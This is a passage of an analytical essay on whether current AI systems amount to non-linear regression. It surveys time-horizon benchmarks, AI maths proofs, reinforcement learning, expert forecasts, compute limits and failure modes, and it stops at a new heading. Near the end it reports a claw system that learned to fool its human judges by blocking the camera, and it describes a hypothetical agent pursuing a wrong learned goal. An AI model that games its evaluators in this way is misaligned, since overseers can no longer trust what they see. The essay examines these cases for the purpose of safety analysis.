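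The same update estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 131 days since 2023, but not every doubling is equally difficult. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed results from 26 systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Lee's figures, the horizon grew from 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 40 minutes with OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, and nearly all of that growth was in the easier range. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, so more recent growth doesn't have this problem.

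### Broad benchmarks and an open problem

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Epoch AI gives each model an ability C and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a. It then chooses all these values so that

1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

comes as close as possible to the scores the models actually got. On Epoch's published figures, GPT-4 scores about 126, GPT-5 scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra scores 167. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to a doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the 17 points between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra, which came out 13 months apart, are worth roughly a tenfold increase in task length. The index covers much more than programming, but like the benchmarks it combines, it mostly reflects problems with answers that a computer can check.

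Scores in mathematics have risen especially fast. In July 2025, Epoch launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a collection of research-level problems with definite answers, and the best model solved about 5% of them. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. The two scores come from slightly different sets of problems, because Epoch corrected the collection in between. A model can also answer a FrontierMath problem correctly without a complete proof.

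On May 20, 2026, OpenAI announced a complete proof that a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős is false. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points on a flat plane can be exactly one unit apart. The corners of a unit square make four such pairs, and leaning the square into a rhombus made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that for very large n, the maximum number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n, and more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1, such as n^1.01. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* describes how an unreleased OpenAI model found a counterexample. Shein (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*, adds that it was a general-purpose reasoning model and that outside mathematicians reviewed the result.

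OpenAI published the proof with a companion paper by those mathematicians. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026), Tim Gowers, a Fields Medalist, called the proof "a milestone in AI mathematics". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said it was the first result an AI had produced autonomously that he found exciting in itself.

This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only retrieve answers, since nobody had written this answer down. The model may have combined known techniques, but mathematicians do that too. *OpenAI Model’s Proof of Erdős Unit Distance Problem* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Gowers, who observed in August that the most notable results proved by language models have tended to be examples or counterexamples. A counterexample can settle a famous question without a new theory, so these successes are weaker evidence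 that a model could develop a new theory.

OpenAI has since made much larger claims that are harder to assess. In September it claimed a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and in October it published 722 manuscripts by the same unreleased model. Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warns that the others may contain errors, according to TNW.

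In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. He added that Anthropic had used Claude to shorten the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Lean checks that a proof follows from its assumptions, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof uses no extra assumptions. A newsletter is also weak evidence for such a large claim. If number theorists confirm the proof, it will be far stronger evidence than the unit-distance proof.

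### Work that is harder to check

AI performs much less impressively in records of everyday work. OpenAI and Google have published data on how often AI completes tasks of different lengths for their own staff. From these data, Naam estimates 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's tasks and the capabilities index are 41 and 33 times as long. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than those extrapolations predict.

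Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task, and someone who knows the code well may be up to ten times faster. Adjusting for that tenfold difference still leaves a gap of three or four times. Staff may also hand over harder tasks as the systems improve, which would hold down the success rate. But METR's follow-up work found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Its tidy, self-contained tasks probably overstate what AI can do unaided in a workplace.

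Epoch tested leading models on its own work, and Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind unpublished papers for a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. This is only two cases, and newer models have come out since.

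METR now tests judgement more directly, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented its results in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the new tasks, citing MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

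Systems that can't do research alone can still speed it up. METR also investigated Anthropic, and The Indian Express summarises the findings in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Since October 2025, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on its own version of the capabilities index. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI assistance and ruled out faster growth in training computation as the cause. Human researchers still direct the work. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. AI's share is therefore uncertain.

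The contrast between proofs and philosophical arguments fits the way developers train these systems. Reinforcement learning requires a score for every attempt, and a computer can score a program or a Lean proof much more easily than anyone can score a research direction.

### Reinforcement learning as weighted fitting

Reinforcement learning uses almost the same arithmetic as pretraining. Let π(y) be the probability that a model writes the answer y to some problem, and let the reward r(y) be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The average reward is

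J = Σ π(y) r(y),

summing over all possible answers. Training should change the parameters in the direction that raises J. Write ∇ for the list of rates at which a quantity changes as each parameter changes. The rate of change of a logarithm is the rate of change of the quantity divided by the quantity itself, so ∇π(y) = π(y)∇log π(y), and therefore

∇J = Σ π(y) r(y) ∇log π(y).

This is an average over the answers the model would write, so a computer can estimate it by sampling some answers and averaging r(y)∇log π(y). Pretraining on a passage of human text y moves the parameters in the direction ∇log π(y), which is the same expression with a weight of 1. The basic policy-gradient method, which dates from 1992, therefore fits a model to its own answers, weighting each one by how well it did.

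Developers usually subtract the average reward of the sampled answers from each reward. Wrong answers then have negative weights, so training makes them less likely. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the objective as raising the likelihood of correct samples and lowering that of incorrect ones. Popular algorithms such as PPO also limit how much a single update can change the model.

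Suppose a model computing 17 × 6 gives 102 a probability of 0.25 and 112 a probability of 0.75. The computer samples two answers and gets one of each. The average reward is 0.5, so the weights are +0.5 for 102 and −0.5 for 112. Making 102 more likely pushes its score up by 0.75 and the other score down by 0.75, as in pretraining. Making 112 less likely pushes the scores in the same directions by 0.25. After multiplying by the weights and averaging over the two samples, the score for 102 rises by 0.25 and the score for 112 falls by 0.25. With a step size of 1, the probability of the right answer increases from 25% to 35%.

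If both samples had been 112, which would happen 56% of the time, neither would have scored above the average, and the model would have learned nothing. A model has to succeed occasionally before this method can improve it, which is one reason developers pretrain first.

The resemblance to regression has limits. In ordinary regression the examples exist before training starts, and none of them has a negative weight. Here the model produces its examples by acting, and they change as it improves and can be better than anything people have done. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver et al., 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a program trained only on games against itself, which beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Its network learned by regression, reducing squared error on the outcomes of games and logarithmic loss on the moves that a search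 had favoured, but the data came from the search and the games.

### What reinforcement learning adds

Yue and colleagues tested whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more often. They compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual problems before and after this training. They measured pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

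Which of two models ranks higher can depend on how many attempts each is allowed. Suppose a base model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and reinforcement learning changes these rates to 90% and 0%. The average score on a single attempt rises from 6% to 45%. But with 256 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only the first.

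Yue and colleagues found this pattern on every benchmark they tried. The trained models scored higher with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another run, reinforcement learning raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. A base model could also solve nearly all the competition problems that its trained version solved.

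Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right answer within 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the chains of thought for the hardest AIME problems that the base model had solved. In five of six clear cases, at least one chain was valid. They found the same pattern in programming problems, where guessing a program that passes every test is almost impossible.

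This is good evidence that short runs of reinforcement learning mostly make existing solutions more likely. It doesn't compare practical usefulness, since someone with 256 answers and no way to check them doesn't know which one to use. The models were also small by current standards, and developers have greatly increased the computation they use for reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues suggest that longer training and repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities.

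In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) tested longer training by training a model with 1.5 billion parameters for over 2,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science and logic puzzles. The trained model succeeded on some puzzles where the starting model failed however many attempts it had. But on some mathematics benchmarks, pass@k at large k stayed flat or fell. The largest gains came where the starting model was weakest. The starting model had already learned from the chains of thought of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, so the experiment didn't test pretraining plus reinforcement learning alone.

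Karan and Du (2025) gave evidence for the other side in *Reasoning with Sampling*. They left a base model's parameters unchanged but sampled its answers differently, raising the probability of each whole answer to a power and rescaling. If two answers have probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, for example, raising them to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 0.84 and 0.16. Without any rewards or further training, this method nearly matched reinforcement learning on a mathematics benchmark and beat it on a programming one. It takes much more computation per answer, and it helps only when the base model already gives right answers higher probability than wrong ones, as it evidently often did on those tests.

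A controlled experiment helps reconcile these results. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained models on artificial problems so that the researchers knew exactly what pretraining had covered. Reinforcement learning extended what the models could do, even when measured by pass@128, but only on problems slightly beyond their existing ability. It could transfer reasoning to a new kind of context if pretraining had included at least a little of that context.

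If a model gets each of ten steps right 25% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn from. Practice on shorter problems might raise its accuracy to 50% per step. It would then succeed about once in a thousand attempts, often enough to begin training on the full problem. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that a curriculum, which orders the training problems by difficulty, can take a model beyond its base. So the limit that Yue and colleagues found seems to come from particular training methods, not from reinforcement learning in general.

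Yue and colleagues' result on distillation bears even more directly on regression. In distillation, a small model learns to predict a stronger model's chains of thought, using the same loss as pretraining. The distilled model they tested solved more problems than its base model, however many attempts each was allowed. Fitting examples can therefore give a model reasoning abilities it didn't have, if something else has already produced good examples.

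### Chains of thought and tools

METR runs every model in a harness, so its time horizons measure the whole system. Marcus thinks much of recent progress comes from code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses, and he counts that progress as a victory for combining neural networks with symbolic methods. He presents this explanation as likely but doesn't measure how much each part contributes.

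When OpenAI introduced o4-mini in April 2025, it reported that the model scored 92.7% on the 2025 AIME without tools and 99.5% with a Python interpreter. The interpreter removed most of the remaining errors, but the model had solved most of the problems without it and wrote the programs that the interpreter ran. Tools can matter far more on longer tasks, where a system needs memory and has to test its work, as with the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses.

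*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested the model without a chain of thought, on short problems that it had to answer immediately. Its 50% horizon was between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute got a similar figure, 30 minutes, on mathematics alone. An earlier study by the same team, with data up to April 2026, had predicted that this kind of horizon could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. The estimate for GPT-6 Astra is rough because the model got nearly everything right on the test. METR's programming tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

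Even so, the fitted function can evidently solve problems that would take a person many minutes, without writing out any intermediate steps. Some of the largest gains were on puzzles and other problems that need several steps in sequence, where a single pass should be weakest. This is consistent with the theorems on transformers, because these problems are short. The test doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because reinforcement learning had also shaped the model's parameters.

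### Regression alone, or as the main component

No published result shows that regression alone is enough, meaning that a model trained only to predict human text could do everything described above without further training or tools. Yue and colleagues found that base models contain many solutions they seldom produce, but a solution that turns up once in a thousand attempts is of little use without a way to recognise it. The systems with the strongest records all had further training, and most evaluations also let them write out their reasoning or use tools.

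The evidence is much better for the claim that regression is the main component. Pretraining and distillation are regression by any definition. Reinforcement learning adjusts the same parameters with the same kind of gradient, and it depends on what pretraining has made possible. The other parts of the system supply what fitting lacks. Attempts and searches produce new data, automatic checks sort good answers from bad ones, and tools do exact calculation. None of these ideas was new when developers added them to language models, so the record also somewhat supports the scaling hypothesis. But developers did more than scale up pretraining.

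A critic could fairly say that a system which generates its own data and runs its own experiments is no longer "just" curve fitting, but would then be giving up the original prediction that systems built around a fitted function would stay narrow and brittle. That prediction can still be defended only for work like designing a useful evaluation or choosing a research direction, where the best systems still fall short and developers have no quick, reliable score to train them on.

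## How the answer changes estimates of when dangerous AI could arrive

The arrival of highly capable AI is easier to forecast if existing methods are enough, because companies order chips and power years ahead and scaling laws give some idea of how much extra computation will improve performance. If it depends on a new idea, no trend predicts when someone will have it. The progress of neural networks was similarly hard to predict. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, the New York Times described an early network, Frank Rosenblatt's perceptron, in the late 1950s as the embryo of a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious. By 1971 hand-written rules had displaced neural networks, which took decades to return.

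### Three numbers behind a forecast

Let s be a person's credence, or degree of belief, that existing methods suffice. Let a be the chance of highly capable AI by some year, say 2036, if they do suffice, and b the chance if they don't. The overall chance is then

s·a + (1 − s)·b.

If a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, a person with s = 0.2 gets 0.14 + 0.08 = 0.22, and a person with s = 0.6 gets 0.42 + 0.04 = 0.46. The dispute over curve fitting can therefore double the estimate. A b of 0.1 means about a 1% chance each year, for ten years, that somebody finds the missing idea and builds the system.

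How much s matters depends on the gap between a and b. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.3, the same change in s raises the total only from 0.32 to 0.36. A sceptic might keep a at 0.7 and s at 0.2 but set b at 0.4 because she expects researchers to find the missing idea fairly soon. Her total would also be 0.46, the same as the enthusiast's, even though they disagree about curve fitting.

Most of the evidence from theorems, trained networks and unfamiliar tests bears on s. The theorems remove some reasons for putting s near zero, and the results in mathematics and on the ARC-AGI-3 games are reasons to raise it. Poor performance at research judgement is a reason to keep it well below 1.

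Scaling laws and time horizons mostly inform *a*, and even people who are confident in existing methods can misjudge it by years. In 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems could plausibly surpass people across a meaningful range of tasks by 2027. In February 2026 the group graded the scenario, found that progress had been about two thirds as fast as it expected, and moved its date to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026).

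Very little evidence bears on b. If the transformer of 2017 and the reasoning models of 2024 count as new ideas, such ideas arrive every several years. If a new idea has to differ from deep learning as much as deep learning differs from hand-written rules, the field has had perhaps one in half a century. AI assistance of the kind METR found at Anthropic could help researchers find a missing idea as well as scale up old ones, so progress with existing methods could raise b even if those methods are never enough on their own.

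A decade without highly capable AI would also be evidence about s. With a = 0.7 and b = 0.1, someone who starts at s = 0.6 should end at

(0.6 × 0.3) / (0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.33.

All these figures concern highly capable AI. A system could be dangerous with much narrower abilities, such as breaking into computers, and s matters less for those abilities.

### What surveys report

The best-known survey result on s comes from the AAAI, a scientific society for AI researchers, which published it in March 2025. The society asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), and 76% of those who answered chose "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the survey's 475 participants, 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America, according to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*.

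The 76% is a share of respondents, not a probability. If everyone in that 76% put the chance at 10% and everyone else put it at 70%, the average s would be 0.24. If "unlikely" meant 30% to the first group, the average would be 0.40. Respondents also chose which parts of the survey to answer, and AAAI (2025) cautions that the 31% who answered its questions about robots and other embodied AI were self-selected. If a similar share answered the questions about AGI, the 76% is a share of about 150 people.

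Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the online publication Cybernews asked a similar question of 103 people who had published or contributed to papers on AI. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports that 52.4% thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% thought current methods were sufficient, and 26.2% thought they might be. Counting each "might be" as half a "sufficient" gives an s of about one third.

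In the same survey, about 66% of respondents gave a surprisingly early date for AGI, saying that it already existed or would arrive within five years. At least 19 of the 103 must have held this view and also thought that AGI needed a breakthrough. Some answers are hard to reconcile, since 23 people thought AGI already existed but only 20 thought current methods were sufficient. Because the survey was small and some answers were inconsistent, it is mainly useful as a reminder that many researchers who think AGI needs a breakthrough expect one soon.

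Larger surveys of arrival dates don't separate s from a and b. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected between 20 April and 11 May 2026 from its regular panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests). The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the valuable non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree such a system exists before 2100. Assuming that happens, the median arrival date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, and experts gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039.

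Multiplying the experts' medians gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039. With b = 0.1, someone with s = 0.17 and a = 0.7 would get a total of about 0.2, and so would someone with s = 0.5 and a = 0.3. The panel's date is therefore almost no evidence of its view of existing methods.

Since 2016, the research project AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. It collected its newest answers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that respondents gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. In the 2016 survey, that date was 2061.

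When AI Impacts asked when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the date was 2042. When it asked when they could take over every occupation, the date was 2098. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply ought to be able to take over every occupation, so the 56-year gap can't reflect a consistent forecast. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reported a similar gap in the previous survey, between 2047 and 2116.

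### What "current approaches" means

People with firm opinions about s often mean different things by it. Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said at Davos in January 2026 that language models will never achieve humanlike intelligence (Fortune, 2026). One reason sceptics give is that people learn from little experience. The Transformer article describes its writer learning to drive in 50 supervised hours. At 30 miles an hour that is 1,500 miles, while Waymo's cars have driven more than 200 million. The gap is a factor of more than 100,000, although the comparison is somewhat unfair because a new driver has already spent years learning how objects and people move.

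LeCun's alternative, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of what comes next, leaving out unimportant details, whereas a language model predicts the exact token. A companion system would act, observe the consequences and learn from them. Transformer reports that a robot using one version of JEPA moved objects it had never seen. But JEPA is also non-linear regression, because it is a neural network that learns to make predictions by gradient descent. So even if LeCun is right to doubt language models, non-linear regression at scale could still produce highly capable AI.

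In a November 2025 interview, Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, described 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and said the field is now "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". He predicted that another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference without transforming what AI can do. His main complaint is that models generalise much worse than people. He still expected a system that learns as well as a person within 5 to 20 years. His views correspond to a low s and a fairly high b in the formula.

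Marcus, who wants neural networks combined with symbolic methods, already counts code interpreters and harnesses as progress. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said in October 2025 that deep learning systems could be less than a decade away from superintelligence. He expected better algorithms to contribute, along with more computation while a model works on a problem. If a language model with a code interpreter and a better training algorithm became highly capable, Marcus could take it as proof that pure scaling had failed, even as Pachocki counted it as a success for deep learning.

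Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has given some of the earliest dates. In October 2024 he wrote that powerful AI, the term he prefers to AGI, "could come as early as 2026", and in January 2026 he estimated that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish within 6 to 12 months. He expects models that are good at coding and AI research to help build their successors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, a competitor that uses similar methods, said, also in January 2026, that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI.

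Fortune (2025) observed that early dates help justify the hundreds of billions of dollars being spent on computing, and that many researchers regard such dates as marketing. Sceptics have incentives too. LeCun and Sutskever both run companies whose investors are betting that scaling language models isn't enough. It is therefore better to judge the reasons each side gives than to count its supporters.

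### Why expert opinion is weak evidence here

Nobody has a record of correctly forecasting AGI, so the best check on expert judgement is how well it did on smaller questions. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and experts on the subject had given it 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). More recently, the institute asked its panel to forecast METR's longest 80% time horizon at the end of 2026, when the longest so far was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast was 3.4 hours, and METR published a value of 3.1 hours while the survey was still open.

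Other forecasts, such as AI 2027, predicted faster progress than has occurred. Experts have underestimated progress on mathematics and programming, but computers can check answers in those subjects, so experts may not have underestimated progress towards AGI by the same amount. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports a median 60% chance that AI will solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. If mathematicians confirm the proof of the Riemann hypothesis reported in November, AI will have solved or substantially helped to solve one 14 years before that date.

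The distant dates may also reflect habit. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2014 finding that forecasters have tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, no matter when they made the forecast. The AI Impacts date of 2042 was 18 years ahead when respondents gave it, and the Forecasting Research Institute's date of 2050 was 24 years ahead. The shift from 2061 to 2042 could reflect real progress, but it could also reflect respondents falling back on the usual answer.

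Survey results also depend on who responds. Only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts invited replied to its latest survey, although Sandkühler and colleagues found that most groups had responded at similar rates in the 2023 round. The invitation list is a likelier source of bias. According to Portfolio, staff at leading AI companies are probably under-represented because those companies publish less than they used to. This could affect the results. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, conducted in August and September 2025, in which the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the people at leading companies. Company staff see unreleased systems, but their wealth and reputations also depend on those systems, so it isn't obvious which group deserves more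 trust.

The AAAI and AI Impacts surveys are also out of date. They predate GPT-5, the disproof of Erdős's conjecture and every model that has done well on ARC-AGI-3. Anyone who has seen those results should give the surveys little weight when choosing s, and no survey with a clear question and a large recent sample has replaced them.

### A missing idea might not buy time

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argues in *Foom and Doom* (2025) that the danger is no less urgent if the field still needs a new idea. He agrees with the sceptics that language models won't reach superintelligence. He expects a different method, closer to how the human brain learns, to get there, and thinks it will need far less computation than today's largest models. Once a system of this kind exists, even one that looks unimpressive, he thinks it would take very little further research to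 build one that far surpasses people.

One of his reasons is that people built science, industry and governments with brains of roughly the same design as their ancestors', without training data showing them how. A learning method that powerful must exist, because the brain uses it. Language models instead start by imitating text that people have already written, which may be why their abilities have grown in step with data and computation.

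The chips that companies have already bought for language models could make the change more abrupt. If a company with 100,000 chips found a method that needed only 100 to train a highly capable system, it could train a thousand such systems at once. It would not have to wait for new data centres, as companies do when progress depends on larger training runs.

The history of deep learning suggests that new methods usually arrive more slowly. The transformer appeared in 2017, and turning it into systems that could do hours of skilled work took most of a decade. A new method would probably begin with poor results and badly tuned software, and developers might combine it with language models gradually. Nobody has found the algorithm Byrnes describes, so his estimate of how much work it would need is a conjecture. The brain shows that efficient learning is possible, but evolution may have needed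 an enormous amount of trial and error to produce the brain's starting point.

But his scenario can matter for planning even if it is unlikely. We can keep a = 0.7 and b = 0.1 and suppose that highly capable AI would arrive with little warning in 10% of cases if it came from existing methods and in 80% if it came from a new one. With s = 0.6, the chance that it arrives by 2036 with little warning is 0.42 × 0.1 + 0.04 × 0.8, or about 7%. With s = 0.2, it is 0.14 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 0.8, or about 8%. Lowering s therefore roughly halves the chance that highly capable AI arrives by 2036 but barely changes the chance that it arrives by then with little warning.

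### Whether adoption sets the pace

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI changes the world only as fast as people can build products with it, learn to trust them and reorganise their work. They expect this to take decades whether or not existing methods can produce highly capable AI, so they think when a capability arrives is the wrong thing to worry about.

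Narayanan defended the idea in April 2025 in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra, then an adviser at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. The conversation, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, discusses how a system that books travel or drives a car meets rare problems that it can learn to handle only by doing the real job. Developers have to wait for those problems to occur, and customers are reluctant to tolerate mistakes in the meantime. This limits progress most where mistakes do the most harm, which Narayanan thinks is why tools that write research reports have worked better than tools that shop.

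Cotra replied that a system might learn most of what it needs from games, simulations and work inside AI companies, where experience is easy to get. After ten million attempts at video games, it might need only ten thousand real-world examples to learn a lawyer's job, instead of ten million. Narayanan agreed that such transfer would count strongly against his position. He also said that a reliable general assistant in 2025 or 2026, one that could send emails and book flights, would greatly change his view.

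Consumer products have so far developed much as Narayanan expected. Observer reports weak demand for AI web browsers from OpenAI and Perplexity, and disappointing results from Walmart's trial of shopping through ChatGPT. The evidence from inside AI companies favours Cotra. The head of Anthropic's coding product said in January 2026 that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, although Anthropic's own figure for May was "over 80%". Narayanan said it would be "really strong evidence" against him if AI companies handed broad decisions to their systems. That hasn't clearly happened, because people still direct Anthropic's research.

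Cotra's strongest point is that AI transforms the economy only once most organisations use it, including cautious hospitals and law firms, but a catastrophe might need only one user. Suppose each of 500 groups has a 1% chance of misusing a new ability within a year, independently of the others. On average, five would misuse it, and the chance that at least one would is over 99%. Criminals don't wait for regulators to approve a product, and an AI company that uses its own systems for research doesn't need customers. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect gradual effects on jobs, but it gives little reason to expect a long wait before the first serious harm.

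Narayanan answers that society can defend the points an attacker has to pass through. Cotra asked him what should happen if a trial showed that AI could guide random high school students through making smallpox. He preferred tighter checks on the sale of the necessary materials, though he could imagine supporting some kind of pause if it would keep the ability from attackers.

### What follows for limits on computation

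Several governments use training computation to decide which AI models need special attention. The European Union's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 17 times as many as Chinchilla took. Rules like this make sense if existing methods are enough to produce highly capable AI, because the most capable models then come from enormous training runs. These runs are hard to hide because they need so many chips and so much electricity, and only a few companies can afford them. A limit on computation would then delay highly capable AI by lowering a.

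Even in that world, a fixed computation threshold would become a less useful guide to what models can do over time. If better training methods halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, then after a little over three years a developer could match a model trained at the threshold using a tenth of the computation. Distillation can also give a small model some of a large one's abilities. The amount of computation also does not determine which abilities a model will have, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that researchers still disagree about how unpredictable these abilities are. Governments would therefore need to test models as well as measure the computation used to train them.

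If the field needs a new idea, the effect of limits on computation depends on how much computation the idea needs. Sutskever's researchers still want big computers, so limits would slow experiments like theirs that might produce the idea. A method that needs as little computation as Byrnes expects would never reach a threshold set for language models, and strict limits on large runs might even encourage more people to look for such a method. A limit on the total number of chips would still help somewhat in his scenario, because whoever found the method would have fewer chips for running copies of the system.

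Monitoring would also have to change. Satellite pictures of data centres and records of chip sales can reveal a large training run, but not that a small team has started getting surprising results. Some companies pursuing alternatives to language models publish their work, but at least one, according to Transformer, tells nobody what it is doing. Regulators would have to learn about its progress from the company itself, through reporting rules based on what a system can do and protection for employees who raise concerns.

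Cotra and Narayanan disagree about almost every date, but both want AI companies to disclose more about how they use their own systems. Narayanan considers this much less restrictive than banning open model releases. Disclosure would reveal rapid progress, whether from a larger training run or a new method, provided the rules also covered companies too small to reach a computation threshold.

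## How the answer changes expectations of what could go wrong

The harm a system can do depends on how well it works and what it can affect, and the name of its training method doesn't determine either. A system made by regression can therefore be dangerous, although people sometimes argue that it can't be because it is only a fitted function. Suppose a bank fits a function that estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent. If a clerk reads the estimates, a mistake wastes a few minutes of her time. If a program freezes accounts whenever the estimate passes 90%, the same mistake can leave a family unable to pay the rent.

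Even the more careful argument, that regression can't do much damage because it produces only narrow, brittle systems, is doubtful. A brittle system in charge of something important can do damage by breaking, and the results in mathematics and on unfamiliar games have weakened the claim that regression produces only such systems. The regression view is more useful for predicting how systems are likely to fail.

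### How a good fit can still fail

One hazard is fitting the wrong target. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a system trained with human feedback to grab a ball with a claw. It learned to put the claw between the camera and the ball, and the people judging it rewarded this because it looked like a grasp. More training on the same feedback would only have made the illusion more convincing.

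Another hazard is that several functions can fit the same data equally well. Suppose a controller should open a valve by x units when the pressure is x, and the training data cover pressures of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The function f(x) = x fits perfectly, but so does

g(x) = x + 0.1·x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3),

because the extra term is zero at all four pressures. At a pressure of 1.5 the two functions nearly agree, since g gives 1.56. At a pressure of 5, which is outside the range of the data, f opens the valve by 5 units and g opens it by 17. An engineer could run a million tests at the training pressures without finding any difference. A measurement at 5 would rule out g, but multiplying the extra term by (x − 5) gives a new function that fits all five points and goes wrong somewhere else.

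The data alone can never exclude every such function, so something else has to, such as knowledge of how valves work. Networks' bias towards simple functions would favour f here, but it helps less when the unwanted rule is as simple as the right one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical agent that learns to reach the door in mazes where every door is red. "Go to the door" and "go to something red" earn the same reward in training. In a maze with a blue door and some red objects, an agent that learned the second rule would navigate skilfully to a red object instead of the door.

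### The loss is not a goal

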